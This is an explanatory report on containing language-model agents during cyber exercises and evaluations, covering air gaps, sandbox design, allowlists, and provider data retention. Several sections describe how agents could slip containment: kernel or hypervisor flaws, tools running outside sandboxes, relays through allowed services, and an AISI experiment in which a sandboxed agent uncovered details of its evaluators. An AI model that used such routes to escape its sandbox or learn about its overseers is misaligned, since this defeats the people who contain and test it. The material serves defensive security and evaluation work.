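# Air-gapped containment of generative AI in security testing and training

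## What is being contained, and in what kind of exercise?

A large language model is a program, trained on text, that produces text, code or commands in response to input. Security teams now use these models in cyber exercises to attack or defend a practice network, or to advise the people doing so. Sometimes the exercise tests the model itself. Containment means keeping the model's actions and the data it handles inside the exercise. The strictest form is the air gap, in which no physical connection joins the exercise to an outside network and people carry data across by hand. Looser forms leave the equipment connected and rely on software rules to block traffic.

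The practice is new. *Ukraine takes part in Locked Shields 2026 NATO cyber exercise* (Rozouvan, 2026) quotes a representative of the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE), which is based in Tallinn and organises two of the exercises described below. The representative called language models a "massive force multiplier" for both attack and defence, and said it did not exist in its current form a year earlier.

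### From the model's output to a command on a machine

A trained model is a file of learned numbers, called weights. The file does nothing until an inference server (a machine and its software) loads the weights and computes a response to an input. In *Exercise Crossed Swords*, Dall and Hladky describe a very simple set-up from 2025 with three parts: openly available models from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models; Ollama, a program that runs them; and Open WebUI, a chat page in the browser. A chat page like this only displays the output as text, and any further action is up to the person reading it.

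An agent goes further, because a second program, the harness, carries out what the model asks for. Dijk, Melella and colleagues (2025), in *Next Steps in Cyber Blue Team Automation*, give a case that is easy to follow through: monitoring software flags an unauthorised process on a critical server, and the model proposes a script to end it. In a typical agent the command travels like this:

1. The harness assembles the input. It joins the model's standing instructions, the alert, and a list of available tools, each with a name, a description and the parameters it takes.
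2. The harness sends this text to the inference server, which runs the weights and returns more text. Here the text is a request to use the remote-management tool, with the name of the server and the command that ends the process.
3. The harness parses the request and checks that the tool exists and that the agent may use it. A cautious design pauses here for a person's approval.
4. The harness hands the command to a sandbox, a restricted environment in which the agent's commands run. From the sandbox a remote-management connection carries the command to the server, and the server's operating system ends the process.
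5. The server's reply comes back to the harness, which adds it to the text and calls the model again. The loop runs until the model returns a final answer or the harness reaches a limit.

Nothing happens to any target machine before step 4. Some designs make this division explicit. For example, *BlueSTAR* (2026), a system for automated cyber defence, has a decision layer that selects actions and a separate executor that applies them to live machines.

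The model has no network connection of its own, but it can reach whatever the tools, the sandbox and the accounts behind them can reach. Designers can use this to limit the model's access. Garside (2026), in *Elastic on Defence Cyber Marvel 2026*, describes how Elastic, a security software company, built agents for a British military exercise and ran every tool query with the permissions of the person asking. An agent could therefore return only documents that the person could already open, however the model phrased its request. Step 2 has a weak point if the model is hosted on its provider's servers, because every pass through the loop then sends text out of the exercise, even when the sandbox is sealed.

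An exercise with live opponents adds a further difficulty because it deliberately exposes the model to attackers. Dijk and colleagues warn that an attacker might manipulate a model into issuing malicious commands.

### Ranges, teams and flags

Most of this work takes place on a cyber range, a replica network built for attack and defence practice. Route Fifty's *How cyber ranges can help build trust in AI* (2026) describes ranges as closed virtual environments that organisers adjust to resemble the real systems participants operate. For example, the CR14 range in Tallinn hosted simulated power grids, transport networks and railway controls for a US–Estonian exercise in May 2026, according to DVIDS's *Maryland Guard and Estonian partners defend critical infrastructure in dynamic cyber exercise* (2026).

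The red team attacks the network and the blue team defends it. Exercise control sets the limits, runs the scenario and can stop play. The meanings of the other colours vary between exercises. ZDNet Korea's *안랩, '락드쉴즈 2026' 참가...NATO 주관 사이버 연합훈련* (2026) describes the white team at Locked Shields as exercise control, the green team as running the infrastructure and the yellow team as handling situational awareness. At Defence Cyber Marvel, *Tines Joins Defence Cyber Marvel 2026 in Singapore* (Day and Spiva, 2026) gives the yellow label to exercise control, while Garside's white team consists of referees and assessors. It matters for containment that someone, whatever their team's colour, has the authority to halt a model as well as a human team.

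A capture-the-flag challenge is a smaller format. The organisers hide a short piece of text, the flag, behind a security problem, and contestants who solve the problem submit the flag for points. No one has to defend anything and scoring is nearly automatic, so the format is convenient for comparing people with machines. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (2026) reports that in November 2025 the training company Hack The Box gave the same 36 challenges to human-only teams and to teams using AI. Overall, the teams using AI solved challenges at 3.2 times the human-only rate, but among the top 5% of teams the ratio fell to 1.69. One human-only team solved all 36, while the best team using AI solved 32. These figures describe people working with AI, so they are weak evidence of what a model would do unaided.

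### Measuring a model and training people

Exercises with a model in them serve two purposes, and the purpose changes what the organisers have to protect.

An evaluation measures the model itself. Testers set it tasks, count what it completes and estimate what it could do for an attacker or a defender. *Autonomous Adversary* (2026) examined agents as a cheap substitute for expert labour in simulated attacks. The agents promised large savings but were often unreliable at handling credentials and keeping a deployment stable, and the paper concludes that experts must keep control of safety and scope. In *BlueSTAR*, a defensive agent worked on live enterprise networks with real industrial controllers attached, whereas earlier research had mostly used simplified simulators.

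An evaluation has to be repeatable, which a large exercise is not. Dijk and colleagues complain that an annual event slows research, and they ask for a test environment that runs automated scenarios many times a year, without the need to recruit a human red team.

Training exercises are meant to improve people's skills, and the model plays attacker, defender or adviser. Four exercises show how much its role varies.

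Locked Shields is the largest of these exercises. CCDCOE's *World's largest cyber defence exercise Locked Shields kicks off in Tallinn* (2026) reports that the 2026 edition had more than 4,000 participants from 41 nations, in 16 teams that had two days to defend a fictional country against about 8,000 attacks. The organisers mention AI "across key components of the exercise" but give no details. A research team has tried AI defenders there for years, and *Automation of Cyber Defense* (Meier, 2025) describes the project's work as early-stage prototypes running in a range. Pihelgas (2026), a member of the team who took part in the March 2026 rehearsal, lists sorting alerts, adding context to them and ranking incidents among the jobs the team has explored for agents. In one undated experiment he describes, several machines had the same vulnerability, and each agent found it separately, at a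 different stage, because the agents had no way to pool what they knew. None of these sources reports a model defending a national network by itself.

Crossed Swords, also a CCDCOE exercise, trains offensive as well as defensive operations. About 240 people from some 40 nations attended in 2025, according to ERR News' *NATO's Crossed Swords cyber exercise gets underway in Tallinn* (2025). AI served as a planning adviser. Headquarters staff worked through NATO's planning procedure first without AI and then with it, querying open models on a self-hosted server of limited power. Dall and Hladky, who directed the exercise, report that the models produced in seconds results that would have taken hours to compile, and that staff needed expertise to judge whether the results were correct and where they had gaps. They give no scores. The comparison also favours the round with AI, since the staff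 had already done the planning once.

A year later, the same exercise used AI agents. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI gives NATO access to advanced cyber defense models* (2026) describes a new training stream at Crossed Swords 2026 in which participants built, deployed and evaluated agents for cyber operations. They used Daybreak, which Help Net Security's *NATO’s AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens* (2026) describes as OpenAI's programme for giving vetted defenders access to its models. The organisers had moved from downloaded models that gave advice on their own server to a provider's models working as agents, and they emphasised human oversight.

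Defence Cyber Marvel 2026, run by the UK Ministry of Defence from Singapore in February, offers the fullest record, though the record is a supplier's. More than 2,500 people from 29 countries took part. According to Garside, every side had a model as adviser:

- Blue teams had an assistant that explained alerts and suggested next steps, and a tool that grouped related alerts into a probable attack.
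- Red teams had an agent that searched their playbooks and the known weaknesses of the range.
- Referees had an agent that compared blue teams' reports with the scoring criteria.
- All participants could put questions to a general helper.

All of them used the same hosted model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which ran in Amazon's London data centres. The organisers logged every call, and Garside counts 2,797 conversations over the exercise.

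Day and Spiva, whose company Tines supplied workflow software to the same exercise, describe their installation as air-gapped, with no internet connectivity. This is hard to reconcile with Garside's account, in which teams joined over VPN (an encrypted link across other networks), Tines used the London model, and tunnels run by the internet company Cloudflare gave access to Tines. The software may well have run on the range's own machines with no open route to the internet, which is a useful restriction but not an air gap in the strict sense.

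A lot of cyber training still involves no AI. In Ohio Cyber Guardian 2026, for example, the Ohio National Guard, state agencies and private companies spent four days simulating attacks and defending against them, and Route Fifty's account mentions no AI in the exercise. It brings up AI-enabled attacks only as something a consultant at a later conference would like to try with clients.

### Why testers take the safeguards off

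Developers train models to refuse requests for help with an attack, and providers add filters that block suspect inputs and outputs. Testers often remove both. In an evaluation, a refusal and a failure both score zero, so a model that refuses may look harmless even if it could carry out the attack. That score is a poor guide to risk, because an attacker may talk a model out of refusing, or may download an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can run) and retrain it. A test with the safeguards off comes closer to showing the most a determined attacker could get. Removing the safeguards also makes sense in training, because a red-team agent that declines to attack gives the blue team nothing to practise on.

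Organisers already treat ordinary security software this way. At Defence Cyber Marvel, Elastic kept automatic blocking switched off in its protection product until late in the exercise, because blocking would have removed most of the red teams' footholds and ended the contest early.

The models at that exercise kept their filters, which covered abusive content, discussion of real classified operations and a range of personal data, including IP addresses, the numbers that identify machines on a network. A model that only advises can work within that restriction, but an agent that had to name its target by address in every command probably could not. The pressure to remove filters therefore grows as a model moves from advising to acting.

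Removing a model's refusals makes the exercise riskier. Refusals are unreliable, but they are one of the few barriers that can stop an intended action before the model writes a command. Without them, only the harness, the sandbox and the network can keep a command aimed at the wrong machine from reaching somebody's real system. The testers have also chosen the configuration in which the model can do the most damage. Isolation, which would be a second line of defence for an ordinary chatbot, becomes the main one.

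### What has to stay in, and what has to stay out

Isolation has to control three flows across the boundary. The most obvious is outgoing actions, when a command, connection or piece of code reaches a machine outside the exercise, as happened in several tests in 2026. The machine's owner experiences this as an attack, whatever the testers intended. It can happen without the agent intending to escape. An agent pursues its goal with whatever it can reach, and if the range has a route to the internet, nothing in the text the model reads reliably marks where the exercise ends.

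Sensitive data can leave without an attack. Whoever runs the inference server receives everything the harness sends to the model, which in security work may include logs, network layouts, credentials and unrepaired vulnerabilities. Dijk and colleagues compare several research tools that use language models to find patterns in system logs. Three of them send the log lines to public models. A fourth, built specifically for security logs, runs local models so that the data never reaches an outside provider. Elastic's assistant has settings that disguise chosen fields before the text goes to the provider, but sensitive data in other fields is sent undisguised.

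The remaining flow is inward, and it threatens measurements more than safety. If a model under evaluation can find a published solution to its challenge, consult another model or get a hint from staff, its score no longer shows what it can do alone. In training, the same help may be appropriate. Elastic's staff answered 125 support requests during Defence Cyber Marvel, which improved the blue teams' training, but an evaluator would have to count each such answer as contamination.

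Training exercises also need containment between teams, because a blue team whose assistant could search the red team's playbooks would learn very little about defence. Elastic therefore gave the red teams a separate installation and each blue team an isolated workspace. Before the exercise, Elastic tested the workspace design with 6,000 machines spread across 50 workspaces, and Garside reports that no data leaked between workspaces.

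## What do physical and logical isolation mean for a language model?

Physical isolation uses hardware to separate a model from outside networks, while logical isolation uses software rules on equipment that stays connected. Testers' published set-ups rely mostly on software rules, though some are called "air-gapped".

### What counts as an air gap

The Committee on National Security Systems sets minimum security standards for US government systems that handle classified information. Its glossary defines an air gap as an interface between two systems that "are not connected physically" and where "any logical connection is not automated" (CNSS, 2015), which means that data crosses only by hand and under human control. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) had already given the same definition, with the example of a person carrying a disk between two computers on opposite sides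 of a room.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) collects its own terms and CNSS's in an online glossary, but warns readers not to treat most entries as "official" or "preferred" definitions for any particular field. CNSS's wording has more force for the agencies and contractors that its instruction covers.

Under this definition, data may still cross an air gap, but a person moves it instead of an automatic connection. The strength of the gap therefore depends on what that person carries and whether they inspect it first. The essay *A Better Air Gap* compares this to a firewall that someone operates by hand, inspecting everything that passes. That comparison assumes more than the definition requires, since the person in Shirey's example only has to carry the disk, not read it.

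NIST's *logical perimeter* entry, also from the CNSS glossary, defines a system's perimeter to include everyone who receives its output, directly or indirectly, "without a reliable human review by an appropriate authority". It gives "air gap" as the common name for the place where such a review happens. Suppose a language model writes a script, and an analyst copies it to a machine outside the exercise without working out what it does. The analyst has moved the data by hand, which satisfies the definition in the *air gap* entry. But nobody has reviewed the script, so the analyst and anyone who later uses it are still inside the logical perimeter. The rules for moving files by hand therefore matter as much as the lack of a network connection.

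Everyday usage is looser than either entry. TechTarget's *air gapping* lists "logical air gaps" alongside physical ones. The documentation of *Docker Sandbox*, a small software project, describes an agent's commands as air-gapped even though another part of the program calls a model over the network. *Securing Intelligence* (Viggh and Tsagaratos, 2026), a paper from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, uses the term for AI systems that run entirely on isolated networks, including the model.

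An air gap separates two systems, so calling a model air-gapped means little without specifying which two. A gap between the practice network and the internet does little to contain the model if the harness is connected to both.

### Separate hardware and one-way devices

Physical isolation requires dedicated hardware for everything in the agent's loop: the inference server, the harness, the sandbox, the target machines, and the switches and storage that connect them. If the exercise shares a switch with an office network and only the switch's settings separate the two, the isolation is logical.

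Radio is easy to overlook because the CNSS definition does not mention it. In October 2022, the CA/Browser Forum, a body of browser makers and certificate issuers that sets rules for the certificates websites use to prove their identity, discussed adding the words "or wirelessly" to the definition. Josefowitz (2022), in *Definition of "Air Gapped"*, worried that readers would think they could meet such a rule in software. In his view, nobody should be able to overcome an air gap without physical interference that leaves evidence, such as a cable where there should be none. Removing a wireless card meets this test, but disabling it in the settings does not, because software can enable it again.

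If a system has no link to the outside, a mistaken firewall rule or a stolen password cannot open one. Even an agent that controls every machine in the room cannot send traffic outside it. This is the main advantage of physical isolation over software rules, which have to be right all the time.

People and their equipment can still cross an air gap. ABC-CLIO's *Air Gapping* gives the best-known case, the Stuxnet virus, which attacked centrifuges in Iran after arriving on a USB drive. It also mentions TEMPEST, a US government programme whose standards recommend minimum distances around isolated computers, because electronic equipment gives off signals that someone nearby could pick up. For most cyber exercises, the USB drive is probably the bigger risk. Separate hardware also doesn't stop an agent from wrecking the practice network or reading another team's files, so organisers need internal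 barriers as well.

A one-way device, or data diode, is network hardware that lets data flow in only one direction. *What is Air Gap Security?*, by the security company Huntress, classifies these devices as electronic air gaps. They do not meet the CNSS definition of an air gap, because a cable joins the two sides and data crosses without a person transferring it. They may still be safer in practice than a person with a USB drive, who can carry files both ways.

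A one-way device affects a language model differently depending on which direction it lets data travel. If data can only travel inward, staff can send in tasks, documents and software updates, but nothing the model writes can come back through the device. If data can only travel outward, staff elsewhere can read the logs as the exercise runs, and the device blocks hints from outside. However, the logs contain whatever data the model has handled. If a program outside acts on what it receives, the model can also affect systems there.

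A hosted model cannot work through a single one-way device, because each call needs a request to go out and a reply to come in. A second device pointing the other way would solve that problem but bring back most of the risk.

### Separation by software

Logical isolation usually combines several kinds of barrier. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes containment as controlling what an agent can do rather than supervising what it does. Its examples are sandboxes, virtual machines and controls on egress, the traffic that leaves an isolated environment.

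Firewall rules are the most familiar of these barriers. A firewall drops any connection that its rules do not permit. This stops most accidental egress with little effort, but it leaves every permitted destination open and depends on the rules being correct.

A tester can easily give an agent internet access by mistake. Inspect, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI)'s open-source software for evaluating AI models, can run an agent's commands in a container, a packaged environment that keeps a program apart from others on the same machine. According to *Sandboxing*, a page of the Inspect manual, the container has no network if the tester supplies no configuration. A custom configuration replaces the automatic one completely, including the line that turns the network off. Docker, the underlying software, then gives the container outbound internet access by default. A tester who only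 wanted to change the memory limit could therefore put the agent online by leaving out that line.

METR, a non-profit organisation that measures what AI models can do, has tried to prevent this mistake in its evaluation platform, Hawk. METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation* explains that a sandbox on Hawk starts with no internet access. A task's author can switch it on at the ordinary setting, but at the strict setting only the configuration for the whole evaluation can do so. If that configuration allows no internet access, Hawk does not start a task that requests it, and the tester sees an error before the run. If the configuration names particular hosts, its list replaces the task's own. Hawk then drops any other hosts the task requested but shows no error, so the tester notices only when connections fail during the run. In both cases, a mistake in the task's own files cannot put the agent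 online. Some versions also enforce the network rules from outside the agent's virtual machine, where code inside it cannot change them.

Separate accounts limit which files an agent can open and which commands it can run. They prevent a good deal of accidental damage, but they fail if the agent finds the password to a more powerful account or a software flaw that lets it raise its own permissions. AISI advises testers not to rely on a restricted account inside a container to hold an adversarial model, because a capable model may gain full control of the container.

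### Why a virtual machine separates more strongly than a container

The difference lies in the kernel, which METR's *Isolation Levels* defines as the core of an operating system. To open a file or send data over a network, a program must send a request to the kernel, which checks the request and carries it out. Code that takes over a kernel controls everything that runs on it.

All containers on one machine (the host) share its kernel. *NIST Guidance on Application Container Security* (Chandramouli, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2017) explains that a container's image should hold only the programs and libraries that the application needs, while the host's kernel supplies everything else. The kernel restricts each container's view, so that a program inside one sees only its own files and processes. If the agent's commands exploit a flaw in the kernel, this restriction fails, and the agent may gain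 control of the host and every other container on it. The blog post *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* gives the example of a flaw in how the kernel reads network packets, which would affect every container on the host.

A virtual machine has its own kernel, which runs on a program called a hypervisor that imitates the hardware of a separate computer. An agent that takes over this kernel controls only the virtual machine. To reach the host, it must also exploit a flaw in the hypervisor, which normally offers far fewer functions to attack than a full kernel does.

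Some options fall between a container and a full virtual machine. gVisor places a second, simplified kernel between a container and the host. Its developers compare this to a virtual machine, because an attacker has to get through two kernels, and say gVisor uses memory and processors more flexibly. Hawk's strict setting uses either gVisor or a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel.

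METR makes an exception for graphics processors, which could matter a lot in work with language models because these chips run most large models. None of Hawk's stronger options can give a sandbox access to one. A tester can still allow it, but the part of the sandbox that uses the processor then runs as an ordinary container on the host's kernel. METR suggests compensating with measures such as blocking internet access, monitoring more closely or using dedicated machines.

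The tasks can also be a reason to use virtual machines. In *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?*, Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues (2026) built DeepRed, a test in which an agent in one virtual machine attacks another over a private network. They rejected containers because containers share the host's kernel, and because some capture-the-flag challenges involve attacking the kernel. Many challenges also come as ready-made virtual machines. The harness sends commands through a local terminal connection on the host, so the agent's machine needs no link to an outside network. After each run, the testers restore the attacking machine to a clean copy, which removes anything the agent left there.

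Even a strong virtual machine can have openings that its owner adds, commonly shared folders. By default, Inspect blocks its Docker containers from writing to the host's files, because an agent could use that access to change the settings for later runs. The University of Cambridge's *Docker sandboxes for agentic AI* describes a microVM in which the agent can see the project it is working on but none of the host's other files. Tools are another opening. Docker warns that tool servers using MCP, a common standard for connecting tools to models, run outside its sandboxes, and that users should treat local ones as trusted parts of the host. The virtual machine's separate kernel gives no protection when an agent sends a legitimate request to a tool outside the sandbox.

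### Tooling, host and network

AISI's protocol for choosing a sandbox brings these barriers into one scheme. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* classifies isolation along three axes:

- Tooling isolation restricts which tools the model can use and whether it can execute code.
- Host isolation prevents the model from escaping to, or compromising, the machine that runs the sandbox.
- Network isolation controls the model's contact with external systems, including the internet.

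A set-up can be strict on one axis and lax on another. The organisers' description of Crossed Swords 2025 suggests that its advisers could only display text in a chat page. If so, their tooling isolation was very tight, and the strength of the container mattered little. DeepRed's agent had strong host isolation and a private network but loose tooling isolation, since it could use a full attacker's terminal and web search.

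At AISI, the senior person responsible for an evaluation and its technical lead decide the right level on each axis case by case. The toolkit offers Docker containers for simple evaluations, Kubernetes for larger collections of containers, and full virtual machines for high-risk work.

Inspect keeps inference, the computation of the model's output, separate from the place where commands run. The harness sits outside the sandbox and sends commands in when the model requests them. Everything that happens in the sandbox therefore starts with a command from outside, where the testers can log it or ask a person to approve it. The sandbox also doesn't need to hold the password for the model service. Hawk, which builds on Inspect, also keeps the model key and the address of the server that handles model calls out of the sandbox.

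The weak point is the harness, which has to read the sandbox's output. AISI expects that an agent might in future use this output to attack Inspect's own code, and says it is considering defences.

The harness also runs tool code outside the sandbox, which its users may not realise. According to the Inspect manual, setting up a container does not move an evaluation's tools into it. A tool's own code runs in the main process, and the sandbox runs only the work that the tool explicitly sends to it. A custom tool can therefore contact the internet even if the container has no network, and the container's settings do not affect the built-in web search.

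All three axes describe what the model can do through its tools. They leave out where the model runs and who receives the text it reads, so an evaluation could have the strictest setting on every axis and still send all its text to another company. AISI handles this separately in its engineering playbook, where the "Isolate" layer covers running evaluations safely and the "Connect" layer manages and records calls to model providers.

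### Why a sealed sandbox with a hosted model is not an air gap

An agent can work in a virtual machine with no network card while its model runs on a provider's servers. The harness runs each command in the virtual machine and sends the result to the provider over the internet as part of the next prompt.

On every pass, the harness sends material from the sandbox to the provider and receives a command back. This arrangement fails both parts of the CNSS definition of an air gap, because the harness and the provider are physically connected and data crosses that connection automatically. To create an air gap, the organisers would have to bring the inference server inside.

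DeepRed's virtual machines, for example, are well isolated, but Al-Kaswan and colleagues reached all ten of the models they tested through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many model providers. Five of the models were open-weight, so the testers could in principle have run those on their own hardware. The agent could also search the web, with a filter that removed the flags and known solutions from the results. This design seems reasonable for a benchmark because its practice challenges are already public, but it would be a poor choice for a replica of an organisation's real network.

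Some providers offer web search or code execution on their own servers. These tools are another route out of the tester's sandbox, because its network rules do not apply there. METR recommends treating the use of such a tool as granting network access, and leaving it off in high-risk evaluations unless the tool itself is being tested. Hawk's operators can block requests for these tools at the strict setting.

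A sealed sandbox is still useful with a hosted model because it stops the agent's commands from connecting directly to machines outside the exercise. When AISI released its toolkit, its main concern was that agents might accidentally damage infrastructure, which the design is well suited to prevent. The design gives much weaker protection to data, and to the integrity of a measurement if the model can look things up through its provider.

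### How each allowed service extends the agent's reach

An allowlist is the list of destinations that an otherwise blocked system may contact. According to AISI, many evaluations need outside services, for example when agents have to browse documentation or work with code repositories. Each entry controls only which machine the agent can contact, and the owner of that machine decides how it handles the agent's requests.

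The simplest consequence is that data can leave. METR notes that none of its network settings can stop an agent from sending data to a host on the list, such as a public package index, where programmers download and publish software. A stricter filter can permit downloads and refuse uploads. Hawk does this for named hosts at its strict setting, and it lets an agent copy a project from the code-sharing site GitHub but not send changes back. METR adds that such a filter restricts the type of request and cannot guarantee that a request carries no information or has no effect on the service that receives it.

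Many services also fetch pages, forward messages or run programs for their users, over their own network connections. METR gives the example of an allowed server that relays traffic for others, which lets the agent reach everything the server relays. The agent can therefore reach the listed services and whatever those services will contact or change at its request. The tester chooses which services to list but usually can't control what they do.

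A page on an allowed site may also bring in the answer to the test, or text written to manipulate any model that reads it. AISI warns that such text, or an agent's own reasoning, could lead the agent to disclose sensitive information to an outside service.

Even an internal service can reveal more than its owners intended. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes an experiment in which a sandboxed agent initially had no outside access except through AISI's internal relays to language models. AISI told the agent to find out as much as it could about its situation. The agent identified the institute by name, inferred a staff member's full name and reconstructed a timeline of the institute's research, using a list of over a thousand model names that it got with one request to a service. AISI tightened the sandbox after each round, but the agent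 repeatedly found other ways to get the same information. Because the agent was told to look, the experiment is weak evidence of what an agent would do unprompted, but it is better evidence that testers underestimate what a permitted service will reveal.

Testers can make each entry narrower. Hawk's intermediary server can limit the sandbox to particular kinds of request and particular pages, and it keeps a log. If a service needs a password, the intermediary adds it, so the sandbox never holds it. By default, however, giving one machine in a Hawk sandbox full internet access also gives it to all the others, except those with networking switched off completely. The safest option is to copy the necessary material into the exercise beforehand and take the service off the list.

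### Five arrangements compared

The table shows the paths that remain in five arrangements when every barrier works as intended, and the main path that opens if a software barrier fails. A local model is one that runs on the organisation's own machines.

| Arrangement | Paths for actions | Paths for data | Paths for outside help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public chatbot in a browser on an ordinary laptop | The user runs what the chatbot writes; tools or accounts that the user has connected to the chatbot | Everything the user types or uploads goes to the provider | The provider's web search; anything the user looks up and pastes in |
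| Hosted model, with an agent in a container that has an allowlist | Listed services and whatever they do on request; the host and its network, if the shared kernel has a flaw | The text of every call goes to the provider; listed services receive whatever the agent sends | Listed services; the provider's web search; staff |
| Hosted model, with an agent in a virtual machine that has no network | Tools that run in the harness or on the provider's servers; the host, if the hypervisor has a flaw | The text of every call, including the output of commands, goes to the provider | The provider's web search; search tools in the harness; staff |
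| Local model, harness and practice network on shared company equipment, behind a firewall that blocks egress | None by design; the company network, if a rule is wrong or someone changes it | Staff who copy files or log in remotely; backups and logs stored elsewhere | Staff; files already on the machines |
| Local model, harness and practice network on separate hardware in their own room, with no radio and an inward one-way device | Staff who carry out the model's proposals elsewhere | Staff, and any drives, phones or machines that leave the room | Anything staff send in through the device; files already on the machines; people in the room |

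Data protection improves most between the third and fourth rows, when the model moves onto the organisation's own servers and the provider stops receiving text. Strengthening the sandbox cannot achieve this, so the organisers have to install and run a model themselves, which has its own drawbacks.

The move to separate hardware in the last row makes the most difference to the agent's actions. The fourth arrangement may be just as tight when configured correctly, but its safety depends on firewall rules that somebody has to maintain and testers have to check. In the separate room, a wrong setting gives the agent no additional access to the outside.

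The right-hand column matters mostly to evaluators, who would want to disconnect an inward device during a test, or at least record everything that passes through it.

Every row includes a path through people, whether users or staff, that software rules cannot remove. METR sometimes asks people to attempt the same tasks as its agents for comparison, using remote command-line access to a sandbox. It acknowledges that they can connect an isolated sandbox to their own computers whatever the network rules are. METR accepts this risk for people it has chosen but does not open the same route for agents.

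None of the five arrangements is an air gap as CNSS defines it. The separate room comes closest and would qualify if the organisers removed the one-way device and carried every file in by hand.

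## Why are public hosted models unsuitable for this work?

A public hosted model is available to anyone who opens an account, needs no special hardware, and is often more capable than a model the team could run itself. Its network connection is a weaker objection to using it, because organisers can restrict the connection fairly easily. They have much less control over the data the provider receives and over changes the provider makes to the service.

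### The connection

Every call to a hosted model crosses the boundary of the exercise, so the organisers have to keep a route open for as long as the model is working. They can make this route very narrow. Immersive (2026), which sells online cyber training, uses hosted models in its practice labs but limits each lab's web traffic to an allowlist of the domains that lab needs. It also ties the keys for the models to the lab's network address, so a key copied out of the lab does not work elsewhere.

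Controls like these, if the organisers set them up correctly, deal with most of the risk that an agent's commands will reach a stranger's machine by this route. They can't stop the exercise's text from reaching the provider, because the connection exists to carry that text. Every team also loses the model at once if the connection fails.

### What a prompt reveals

An agent's harness sends the model's provider whatever the tools return, whereas a person typing into a chatbot can choose what to leave out. The harness usually resends the earlier text with each call, so if the agent finds a password in its first few steps, the provider receives it many times.

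The risk from text sent to the provider depends on the network it describes. Text about a range that the organisers invented and will soon delete is almost useless to anyone else, but text about a close copy of a power company's control system may be a good guide to attacking the real one.

Viggh and Tsagaratos make the risks of public hosted models a central part of their case for air-gapped systems. They say that cloud providers can see everything their clients ask, and they cite the leak of Samsung's source code through ChatGPT. They are right about visibility, but two of their other concerns are weaker. They warn that a provider may expose data through training, which is less of a risk under current business terms. They also list prompt injection, in which hostile text manipulates a model, as a danger of cloud services, but a model on an isolated network can read hostile text too, especially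 in an exercise where a red team is free to plant it.

Some organisers may not send the data to a public hosted model because the law or their employer's rules forbid it. *Large Language Models*, DeLaCerda's guide for US military lawyers, explains the rule for controlled unclassified information, a broad category of government material that is sensitive but not secret. Defense Department staff may handle it only on the department's own systems or those of approved contractors, so they may not put it into a commercial model that lacks this approval.

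DeLaCerda gives two reasons to doubt that removing sensitive details first is an adequate workaround. The line between protected and unprotected information is often unclear, so people will make mistakes. The model's answers also become less useful as the input becomes more abstract, which tempts people to add the details back. Removing details is an even bigger problem for an attacking agent than for a lawyer, because the agent can't do much without a network's addresses and software versions.

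### What the providers keep

Data retention terms depend on the type of account. On Anthropic's consumer plans, users who allow training on their chats also allow the company to keep them, in de-identified form, for up to five years. A participant who pastes an exercise log into a personal account may therefore put the log under terms the organisers never agreed to.

Business terms are stricter. The table compares the terms that OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, and Anthropic apply to customers who connect their own software to a model through an API (a programming interface). The terms are as of November 2026 and come mainly from OpenAI's guide to data controls, Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* and Anthropic's *API and data retention*.

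| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the customer's data | Only if the customer opts in | Only with the customer's express permission |
| Ordinary retention | Logs for detecting abuse, which may include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days; some features store data until the customer deletes it | Inputs and outputs for up to 30 days; some features store data for longer |
| Grounds for keeping data longer | Legal requirements; protecting OpenAI's services or other people from harm | Legal requirements; enforcing the usage policy |
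| Text that safety filters flag | No separate fixed limit | Up to 2 years for the text and up to 7 years for the filters' scores |
| Zero retention | With approval, for some features only | With approval, for some features only |

The 30-day figure is probably too low for a security exercise, because providers keep data longer when a filter suspects misuse, and a red-team agent's prompts look a lot like misuse. An organiser who relies on ordinary retention should plan for the longer periods, at least with Anthropic, and for the possibility that a person will read the text.

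Anthropic has the clearest published rules on staff review, though they cover only its most capable models. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that by default no employee can read the retained conversations. If an automated system flags something, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and each access is recorded in a log they cannot alter. This is a reasonable safeguard against casual snooping, but it doesn't help if the exercise's rules forbid any outsider to see the material.

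Legal disclosure is harder to plan for. Both companies keep data past their deletion periods where the law requires it, and a court or government agency may order a company to hand over what it holds. The organisers may have little say in how the company responds. Shorter retention reduces this risk because a provider can't hand over text it has already deleted.

Location also affects which country's authorities can make such demands. OpenAI lets approved customers choose a region for stored data. In November 2026 it offered storage in ten regions but could run the model within only three of them: the United States, Europe and the United Arab Emirates. A British organiser could store prompts in the UK while OpenAI processed them elsewhere.

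### Refusals and vetted access

Providers filter security requests heavily and accept that the filters will block some legitimate work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the filters for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check requests and outputs for signs of a harmful cyber task. They block clearly dangerous requests, such as building a chain of software exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as looking for vulnerabilities, which attackers and defenders both do. Anthropic also deliberately blocks some requests that it believes are probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones get through. It made this "safety margin" much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

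This trade-off seems sensible for the general public, but it makes the model a poor attacker in an exercise. OODA Loop's *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* reports that many defenders also face high refusal rates across the leading models. The public version of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, refuses advanced cyber requests. As OpenAI prepared the release in September, Fortune (2026) reported that only a small group of testers, including the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, would get the model's full cyber capabilities.

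Providers answer this objection with vetted access, which gives approved security teams a model with fewer restrictions. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Blue gives approved users GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual cyber filters around it, and Red gives them GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model made for security work.

The difference between the tiers is very large. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) gives the share of advanced cyber requests that each version answered in testing, with prompts on subjects such as bypassing a login or gaining higher permissions:

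| Version | Requests answered |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol through Daybreak Blue | 2% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95% |

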